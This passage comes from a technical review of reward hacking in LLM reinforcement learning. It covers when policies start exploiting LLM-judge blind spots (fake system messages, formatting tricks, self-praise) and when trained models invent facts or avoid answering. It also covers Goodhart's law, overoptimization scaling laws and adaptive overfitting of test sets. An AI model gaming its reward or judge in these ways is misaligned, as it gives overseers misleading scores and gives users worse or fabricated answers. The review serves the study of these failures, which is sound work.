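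Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. After it, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 problems shared one. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, that answer becomes less likely on the others too. With a separate copy of the network for each problem, the effect almost disappeared. In the analysis, a wrong answer tends to spread if the share of its probability on problems where the verifier accepts it is higher than the policy's overall acceptance rate. This is close to comparing f with q. The acceptance rate rises as the policy gets better at the task, so an exploit can spread early in training and shrink later.

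The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the effect depended heavily on the learning rate. The shared wrong answer spread much further with GRPO. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this result helps explain why the weak Python tests Zhang studied did so little damage, since the errors in those tests differed from exercise to exercise.

Easy tasks don't always protect against reward hacking. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes small experiments that trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts under rules such as a fixed number of sentences. The reward combined credit for following the rules with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers by step 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, and by step 47 when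 only the easiest rule counted. With seven rules and partial credit, it took 77 steps.

The two results differ because the rewards were structured differently. Prime Intellect added the bonus to the task reward, so a model that had mastered an easy task could still earn more by including the word. Lyu and colleagues' judges could only accept or reject an answer, so on an easy problem an exploit earned no more than a correct answer.

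The order of the problems can also affect how soon exploitation begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with a loophole in the tests and found that exploitation began earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other orderings. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come last, and models write few correct programs for those that could compete with the exploit.

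### Closing one blind spot, and what comes after the first

If exposure determines which blind spot a policy exploits first, blocking that one should lead the policy to exploit the one with the next-highest exposure. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions, then repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which the policy hadn't exploited first, and the first exploit stayed the same. In a third, it blocked the original first exploit, and the pattern with the next-highest exposure replaced it.

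The prediction for the fourth run was wrong. A fake system message had the highest remaining exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's ordinary answers. The policy gained little from using the message, so it stayed rare, and the policy exploited the third-ranked pattern first. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original first exploit, it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. A developer who fixes blind spots one at a time may gain very little from each fix if several others have similar exposures.

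The first exploit doesn't always last. In three of the two-pattern runs, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end. These later patterns had starting exposures of 0.9 to 1.5, below the level at which any pattern took off in the main runs.

This also follows from comparing each answer with its group. At the start, the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers, so "{" at 69% and "Thought process:" at 86% are both far above average, and the more frequent one spreads faster. Once "{" fills most of the groups, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%. Another "{" then has almost no advantage, but "Thought process:" is still 17 points above average. In all six runs with a second exploit, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. A second pattern can only take over if the policy still writes it, however. In one run, a pattern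 with a 90% acceptance rate had already vanished from the answers, and the first exploit remained.

### Blind spots for style

The patterns in Lyu and colleagues' study replace the answer completely. Many judges also have milder blind spots, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain certain phrases, which a policy can exploit while still answering the question. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted four of these to measure how soon a policy would find each one. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature. Because the two scores are separate, the experimenters can see when the bonus starts to drive the reward.

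They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and rewarded one feature per run. They dated the onset to the step when the bonus had visibly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table gives each run's onset, with an odds ratio in brackets.

| Rewarded feature | Instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
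| Certain words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Friendly closing phrases | no exploitation | 68 (1.02) |
| A three-part structure | 301 (0.86) | no exploitation |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value below 1 means good answers were less likely to have the feature than poor ones. Features with low ratios generally had late onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to occur in good answers, training on the task makes it more common even without the bonus, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. They call this the bias's *discoverability*.

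*Exploitability* is how fast the feature spreads after onset. Most features spread quickly. In the health run that rewarded certain words, the words went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. The three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The structure seems to have been hard for the model to write. When Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, the model got it right 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

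Exploitation began earlier when the bonus was larger. For certain words in the health task, the onset moved from step 133 to 91 to 70 as the bonus rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0. So two policies trained for the same number of steps with the same judges can start exploiting an error at very different times, depending on what the error is and how large a bonus it earns.

The link with the odds ratio rests on six runs, and exposure could be a simpler explanation, since features with late onsets may just have been rare at the start. Wang and colleagues think rarity explains the two runs without exploitation, and that longer training might have led to it.

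Self-praise had the latest onset in both tasks but also the lowest final score in both. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4, and the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1.

### The arithmetic of rare exploits

The unseeded policy gives a rough idea of how much volume matters when an exploit is naturally rare. It produced 19 pattern answers in 174,760, so a step of 256 answers would contain about 0.028 of them. Even if the judge accepted every one, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns would be below 0.03. At that rate, the policy would need more than 10,000 steps, or about 2.8 million scored answers, to earn 300 rewards, which is near the low end of what exploitation took in the seeded runs. In one run with an unseeded policy and a vulnerable judge, only 5 of 76,800 answers followed any of the patterns, and no pattern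 became common.

The next table compares the unseeded policy with a seeded pattern at other amounts of scoring. The seeded pattern has an exposure of 1.92, the lowest at which exploitation occurred in the main runs.

| Answers scored | Comparable in size to | Rewards for exploits, unseeded policy | Rewards for exploits, seeded pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | a few thousand direct human labels | 0.5 | 38 |
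| 76,800 | one run by Lyu and colleagues | 8 | 580 |
| 1 million | the summarization run by Stiennon and colleagues | 110 | 7,500 |
| 5.3 million | the R1-Zero run | 580 | 40,000 |

These figures are extrapolated from one small model on the assumption that the propensity never changes. If it doesn't, a policy trained on 5,000 directly labeled answers would probably be rewarded at most once or twice for any one of the 14 patterns, even if the labelers accepted all of them. A policy trained on several million judge verdicts would collect enough rewards for exploitation to become plausible. This is the strongest quantitative case that plentiful feedback lets a policy find errors it would miss with scarce feedback.

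It has several weak points. The 300 rewards would arrive over thousands of steps instead of about a hundred, and the policy learns a lot in that time. Lyu and colleagues observed that seeded patterns fade unless the judge accepts them, and a rare pattern could fade before it earned much reward. Developers tend to choose judges that are harder to fool. One of the seven judges accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. On the other hand, Lyu and colleagues looked for only 14 patterns, and a larger model could find others.

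A few thousand answers can also be enough if the exploit is common or the training is aggressive. In another experiment, Prime Intellect asked its model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 steps, or about 2,300 scored answers at 128 stories per step. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps, or about 5,800 answers, to reach half. Lyu and colleagues' fit would have put the onset for "midnight" near step 140. Prime Intellect's learning rate was a hundred times theirs, which probably explains much of the difference, so 300 rewards is not a general constant.

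Prime Intellect concluded that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, but its experiment did not test any exploit as rare as one in ten thousand answers. The rarest word it tested, "Tuesday", began at 0.16% and had reached 48% when training stopped at step 100. The published starting rates appear to be based on 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" had appeared once.

Such rates are also hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensities from 4,000 answers per policy and set of problems. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 answers could still have an exposure as high as 0.19 rewards per step. If the rate stayed at its starting value, the pattern would be rewarded at most 57 times over 300 steps, which is probably harmless, but up to 1,900 times over 10,000 steps. Developers therefore need a larger sample before a longer training run to rule out an exploit.

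EleutherAI, a research group, tried to get around this problem by giving a model the opening words of reasoning that led to an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to start that way. The group hoped to compare an exploit's estimated rate with the total number of answers in a run. At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were about 600 to 100,000 times too low. The method looked for deliberate exploits, so it missed most of the early ones, which came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in a faulty program. The model had learned its exploits by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

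### What happens if only the number of answers changes

In the exposure formula, the number of answers per step, the propensity and the false-positive rate are interchangeable. Lyu and colleagues varied the last two, but the number of answers may not work the same way, because training algorithms usually average the update over all the answers in a step. Doubling the number of answers then doubles the number of rewards for an exploit but halves the weight of each, unless the developer also raises the learning rate.

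Alternatively, each step may multiply an exploit's frequency by some factor. Doubling the starting frequency would then bring the onset forward by a fixed number of steps instead of halving it. Prime Intellect's results look like this. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start, but its onset came only about 4 times as early, and above a frequency of 1% each doubling saved three to five steps. Lyu and colleagues also tried a formula of this type on their data. It ranked the onsets a little less accurately than exposure did, but 14 onsets are too few to make the difference decisive.

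The two accounts predict different effects from scoring more answers per step. If exploitation needs a fixed number of rewards, scoring twice as many answers per step halves the number of steps before it starts. If it compounds, extra answers mostly make the average update less noisy, and they hardly change when exploitation starts once the policy writes the exploit regularly. The equations of Moya and colleagues show why, because they use the exact average update, as if the policy wrote unlimited answers at every step, and the exploit still grows at a finite speed. Under the compounding account, scoring more answers matters mainly at the beginning, when an exploit is so rare that many steps pass without an example.

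Deng and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, with 8 to 64 answers per problem, and defined the onset of exploitation as the step at which half of the answers exploited a loophole. In most runs, the model could write a test function that the grader would then run. They found that more answers per problem can make the onset earlier, which they attribute to a larger sample being more likely to contain a rare exploit.

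Their comparison doesn't isolate volume, though, because the number of answers per problem is also the GRPO group size. With an accept-or-reject reward, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of about 3.8 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. They also measured the onset in steps, and a run with 64 answers per problem scores four times as many answers per step as a run with 16. Unless the larger run's onset came in a quarter of the steps or fewer, its policy needed more scored answers to reach it. The scorer was also a set of tests with a deliberate hole, and such a scorer may not behave like an LLM judge.

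Other factors also affected the onset in these runs. Policies that began with a higher rate of exploitation sometimes took longer to reach the halfway mark, and identical setups gave quite different results. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs of the same kind, the error averaged 24%. They also built a simulator from runs of a smaller model and used it to choose four problem orderings that should delay exploitation. In real training, the onset came 97% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones, using the same number of answers per step.

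More answers per problem also help the policy learn the task. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on one moderation task rose from 0.17 with 8 answers to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On a second task, performance at the same three settings was 0.53, 0.62 and 0.64. The study didn't measure exploitation, so it can't show whether the policies would have become good at the task before they found the judge's errors.

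No published experiment appears to change only the number of answers an LLM judge scores. Such an experiment would keep the policy, judge, learning rate and group size fixed and vary the number of prompts per step. It would also have to report when exploitation began, in both steps and scored answers, and how well the policy did the task at that point. Lyu and colleagues' runs each took between two and seven hours on a single graphics processor, so a lack of compute doesn't explain why the experiment is missing.

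## How far a proxy can be optimized, and what more labels buy

A policy trained on an imperfect proxy learns from both the proxy's correct scores and its errors. At first the correct scores usually matter more, and the answers improve. How long they keep improving depends on how hard the policy optimizes the proxy and how good the proxy is, which depends partly on the label budget. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this extensively in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human labelers, so they could easily get a "gold" score for any answer and see where the gold reward peaked.

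### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-n selection it followed

R = d(a − b·d)

and under reinforcement learning with PPO it followed

R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold reward. The coefficient a describes the initial rise in R, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce R. Both depend on the proxy and take different values in the two formulas.

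The experimenters found these formulas by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fit the data. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), but it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start of optimization, where its slope would be infinite.

To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, a − 2bd, to zero. This gives

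d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b)

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. At 9 nats, the best of about 22,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.75 standard deviations, and at 16 nats it is zero.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

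d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·e^(a/b − 1)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak under reinforcement learning is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90. The peak distance depends exponentially on a/b, so a slightly better proxy moves the peak a long way. Cutting b by 10% moves it from 20 nats to 35 and raises the gain to 1.07, while the same cut in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 4 nats to 4.9. The gain also declines more slowly past the peak under reinforcement learning. At one and a half times the peak distance, reinforcement learning has lost about a tenth of its maximum gain, compared with a quarter for best-of-n.

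These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are less regular. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a very small proxy of 12 million parameters. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which it scored far above the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it too makes mistakes that most people wouldn't.

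### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind it, following Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. The *regressional* form comes from noise in the proxy. In the *extremal* form, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not in extreme cases. In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In the *adversarial* form, another agent manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues think their models were too weak for the adversarial form and explain their curves mainly by the regressional and extremal forms.

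A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will run into the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best, so the coach should expect some disappointment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

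The size of the disappointment is easy to calculate if the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected value of one such variable given another is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. The covariance of X with X + Z is just the variance of X, so

expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

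If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, an answer with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 1.5. If better labels cut the noise variance to a quarter, the expected gold reward rises to 2.4.

In this model, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise less than the proxy reward, but it can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute part of the slower climb (the coefficient a) to regressional effects and the decline (the coefficient b) mostly to extremal effects, in which the proxy's scores stop tracking quality as the policy moves away from the answers in the proxy's training data.

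A single blind spot can produce the whole curve. Suppose a proxy scores ordinary answers without error but gives its highest score to one kind of bad answer, which the policy writes once in a thousand tries. Ordinary answers have gold rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the bad answer has a gold reward of −2.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a bad one is among them | Average gold reward of the chosen answer |
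|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 |

This proxy would be right more than 99% of the time on a test with randomly chosen pairs of answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained on those reward models. Cases like this proxy may help explain the weak correlation.

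Theoretical work reaches the same conclusion more generally. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a proxy equal to the goal plus noise. Normally distributed noise has only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough (the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the noise is independent of the goal and finds that dependence doesn't change the result when both the noise and the goal have thin tails. The proxy's rare, extreme errors therefore matter more than its average error.

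### Proxy size, policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the number of comparisons constant. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a worked for every proxy size, and b fell as the proxy grew, so a policy could be optimized further against a larger proxy before the gold reward began to fall.

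Making the policy larger had much less effect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, so the larger policy did not seem to find the proxy's errors much sooner. It gained less because it started out better. This is weak evidence about today's models, because it comes from only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

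Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. The penalty increased the proxy reward reached at a given distance from the initial policy, but the gold reward at that distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other runs.

In a later experiment with a penalty, the gold reward plateaued instead of declining. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps against reward models of similar size. In one run they describe in detail, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward, depending on the combination of policy and proxy, had no matching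 gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, and the gold reward did fall slightly in a run with a weaker penalty.

A flat average can still hide bad behavior. Policies trained on one of the two proxies learned to invent details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies, and did so on 97% to 100% of test questions about them. Policies trained on the other learned to avoid answering, and left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy.

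The same KL divergence, measured in nats, corresponds to different amounts of optimization under different methods. In best-of-n selection, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach the same gold reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) confirms the difference with newer methods. Best-of-n came close to the largest reward gain possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. A KL limit that is safe for best-of-n is therefore not a sensible limit for a GRPO run. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

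Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the policy directly on preference labels, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well, and the best-of-n formula fitted it about as well. Policies with a loose limit on divergence often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Overoptimization also doesn't require a large volume of feedback, since nobody scores the policy's own answers during this kind of training.

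### What happens with more labels

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. More data also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

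New comparisons improved the proxies more than further training on old ones. Random guessing gives a loss (the error measure in reward-model training) of 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons, the average loss was 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The threshold may be peculiar to this setup. Gao and colleagues observed that larger models don't reach it much earlier, but they mention that other, internal findings contradicted this.

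Wang, Du and colleagues measure the benefit more clearly. When they picked the best of 64 answers using a proxy trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The share was 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000. The gold reward didn't fall with any of the proxies, even when they picked from 256 answers, but that is only about 4.5 nats of optimization.

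Results with very small proxies are less consistent. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a random quarter of the labels flipped. The familiar rise and fall in gold reward was more apparent with less data. But some proxies lowered the gold reward as soon as n increased. Others with noisy labels, including some trained on 80,000 comparisons, lowered it or left it flat at first and raised it only at large n. More labels therefore don't guarantee the familiar curve if the proxy is too weak to learn from them.

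The kind of data matters as well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula in which each tenfold increase in comparisons raises a reward model's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. *WorldPM* (2025), which used 15 million preference examples from public forums, found that as the data grew, reward models kept improving at spotting deceptive answers but not at predicting subjective preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on existing public preference datasets combined did no better than one trained on a curated mixture, and concludes that accumulating preference pairs isn't enough by itself.

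### A joint law for labels and divergence

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found a simpler relationship by looking at the highest gold reward a policy can reach. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the *divergence budget*, the largest KL divergence the policy may have from its starting point, the attainable gain grows roughly as

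√min(log M, K)

More optimization soon stops helping when there are few labels, and extra labels don't help if the policy is only lightly optimized.

The law comes from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Labelers compare M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without regard to its reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the labels in any way at all, provided it stays within K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain is at most

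σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof has two halves, one for each limit.

**The limit from divergence.** A standard inequality connects averages under two policies. For any quantity f that depends on the chosen answer,

average of f under the trained policy ≤ K + log( average of e^f under the starting policy )

Let f be t times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds μ, where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy the rewards are normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

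gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so the best bound comes from the t that minimizes the right side, which is t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K). At 8 nats, for example, no policy can gain more than four standard deviations, however good its proxy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already shown that a bound of this form also holds when extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

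M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so each unlabeled answer has an expected reward of μ, and choosing one gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from labeled answers relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those.

Now suppose, generously, that the labels revealed the exact reward of each of these answers. The best possible policy would pick the highest one, or an average answer if they were all below average. Call its gain Z. Then e^(tZ) can't be larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over the relevant labeled answers, and the average of that total is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Since the average of tZ is never more than the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ),

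gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near the upper bound. They take about √(2M) answers and have the labelers compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. A policy that picks the highest-ranked relevant answer within its budget gains about σ√(2·min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when both K and the number of relevant ranked answers are large. Taking the square root of a number halves its logarithm, so the guaranteed gain and the upper bound differ by a factor of at most about √2.

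We can also compare the two limits by how rare an answer is. With K nats, a policy can concentrate on a kind of answer that was originally a fraction e^(−K) of its output, but M comparisons are unlikely to include a kind much rarer than one in 2M. Once K is well above log M, the policy can settle on answers unlike any that the labelers saw. The bad answer in the earlier example, which appeared once in a thousand tries, would turn up about once in 500 comparisons of random answers and about 100 times in 50,000.

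### What the law implies

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow with log(pM). Multiplying the number of labels, M, by ten therefore adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the budget. In best-of-n selection, picking from ten times as many answers also adds about 2.3 nats of divergence, so ten times as many labels support picking from ten times as many answers.

The attainable gain grows much more slowly. The next table uses the simplest version of the law, in which the gain equals σ√(2 log M).

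| Comparisons | Divergence they support (nats) | Attainable gain (standard deviations) | Relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 1.17 |
| 60,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 1.31 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 1.40 |

Using 500 times as many labels raises the attainable gain by about 40% if every labeled answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1). If only 1% were relevant, the upper bound on the gain would rise by about 84% over the same range, from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. When labels transfer poorly to new prompts, any given number of them allows a smaller gain, but adding more labels helps more.

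### The experiment

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had given chatbots on a public comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to pick the best of n answers, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n.

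They then fitted four curves to the results from ten training-set sizes. For the smallest proxy, these explained the following shares of the variation:

| Gain grows with | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference. The results barely changed when the experimenters replaced best-of-n with a gentler method that weights every answer according to its proxy reward. This method approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the experimenters didn't train any policies.

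The experiment is strong evidence that returns to labels diminish roughly logarithmically, but much weaker evidence for √log M over log M. The two fit equally well with the smallest proxy, and statistical tests favored √log M only for the two larger proxies.

The fits don't confirm the 40% figure either, because each curve had a free starting level. They tested the shape of the growth, not its size relative to the gain at 600 comparisons. The results also raise doubts about the assumption that p = 1. Picking the best of 8,192 answers uses about 8 nats. If all labels were relevant to all prompts and the upper bound were exact, K would become the smaller limit at around 1,500 comparisons, and more labels would bring no further gain. But the gain kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. Either the labels were relevant to only a small share of new prompts, or the proxies extracted much less from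 each label than an ideal policy could. The 40% figure is best treated as a rough guide.

Several other assumptions limit what a developer can conclude:

- The labelers' pairs don't depend on earlier labels or on what the policy is doing. A developer who retrains the proxy on the policy's latest answers is outside the theorem.
- The gold standard is a model, so the experiment measures how well a small model can learn a large model's preferences. Human preferences may be harder to learn.
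- The theory treats rewards as independent and normally distributed. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues checked, the rewards were skewed toward low values, and the law fitted the overall results anyway.
- They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The 600 comparisons in the smallest set came from just two prompts, so part of the improvement may be due to more varied prompts.

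The theorem puts a ceiling on the gain in gold reward, but it doesn't imply that the gold reward will fall. A policy could in principle reach the ceiling and stay there. If a proxy gave each answer its correct expected gold reward given the labels, optimizing it would never cause a decline, because raising the proxy reward would raise the expected gold reward by the same amount. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which it calls the easiest to beat because a correct statistical estimate already allows for the noise. Real reward models misestimate the expected reward of unfamiliar answers, which causes the declines that Gao and colleagues observed.

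### More labels against more optimization

Adding labels before training moves the peak further out and usually raises it. Generating and scoring more answers with the same proxy moves the policy toward the peak and then past it, so a developer who keeps doing this without adding labels will eventually overoptimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about far more capable systems. In their model, an AI that pursues a fixed and slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe if it is competent enough, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

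When a reward model trained on human labels scores the policy, the peak comes after less optimization if there are fewer labels. This counts against the idea that scarce human labels give a policy fewer flaws to exploit.

Cheap machine labels can enlarge M, but they train the proxy on the preferences of the machine that produced them. Random mistakes in the labels largely average out, as the experiment with noisy labels suggests, but the proxy learns the systematic ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own setup, which can't capture any difference between what labelers prefer and what people want.

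The joint law gives a rough estimate of when cheaper labels are worth it. If AI labels cost a tenth as much as human ones, 50,000 AI comparisons cost the same as 5,000 human comparisons. With p = 1, the larger number of labels raises the attainable gain by about 13%, measured by the AI's own preferences. Suppose the AI's preferences and people's are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r. A gain of one standard deviation in the AI's preferences is then worth r standard deviations in people's, so the AI labels are the better choice only if r is above about 0.89. This accounts only for regressional error. If the AI labeler also has blind spots that the policy can reach, r would have to be higher still, and a correlation measured on ordinary answers, however high, can't rule out such blind spots.

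## What repeated queries reveal about a fixed judge

A policy learns about its judge only from the judge's replies, apart from what it already knows about judges in general. Limiting the number of replies and the information in each should therefore limit how closely the policy can fit the judge's errors. About a decade ago, statisticians worked out such limits for a simpler judge, a fixed set of test questions that people query repeatedly. Their results apply only partly to LLM judges.

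### Why reusing a test set misleads

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a *holdout set*, which is labeled data kept aside for testing. The score is trustworthy because the model does not depend on those particular labels. If a developer tests 500 models, all fixed in advance, on 10,000 labels, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 2.2 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. Testing more models with the same precision requires few extra labels, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

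This guarantee no longer holds once one reply influences the next query. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how many such adaptive queries researchers can answer accurately from a dataset of n points, where each query is for the average of some quantity, such as a model's error rate. If the replies are exact averages over the data, n points support only about n queries. Adding a little independent noise to each reply raises the number to about n². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do much better.

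### Random guessers that appear to beat chance

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how easily exact scores mislead in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard grades them against hidden labels.

Suppose the n hidden labels are coin flips, so nobody can do better than 50% on new ones. A contestant submits k sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the most common guess for each label.

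The accuracy of a random guesser varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). About half of the guessers land above 1/2, and those are on average 0.8 standard deviations above it, so each has an accuracy of about

1/2 + 0.4/√n

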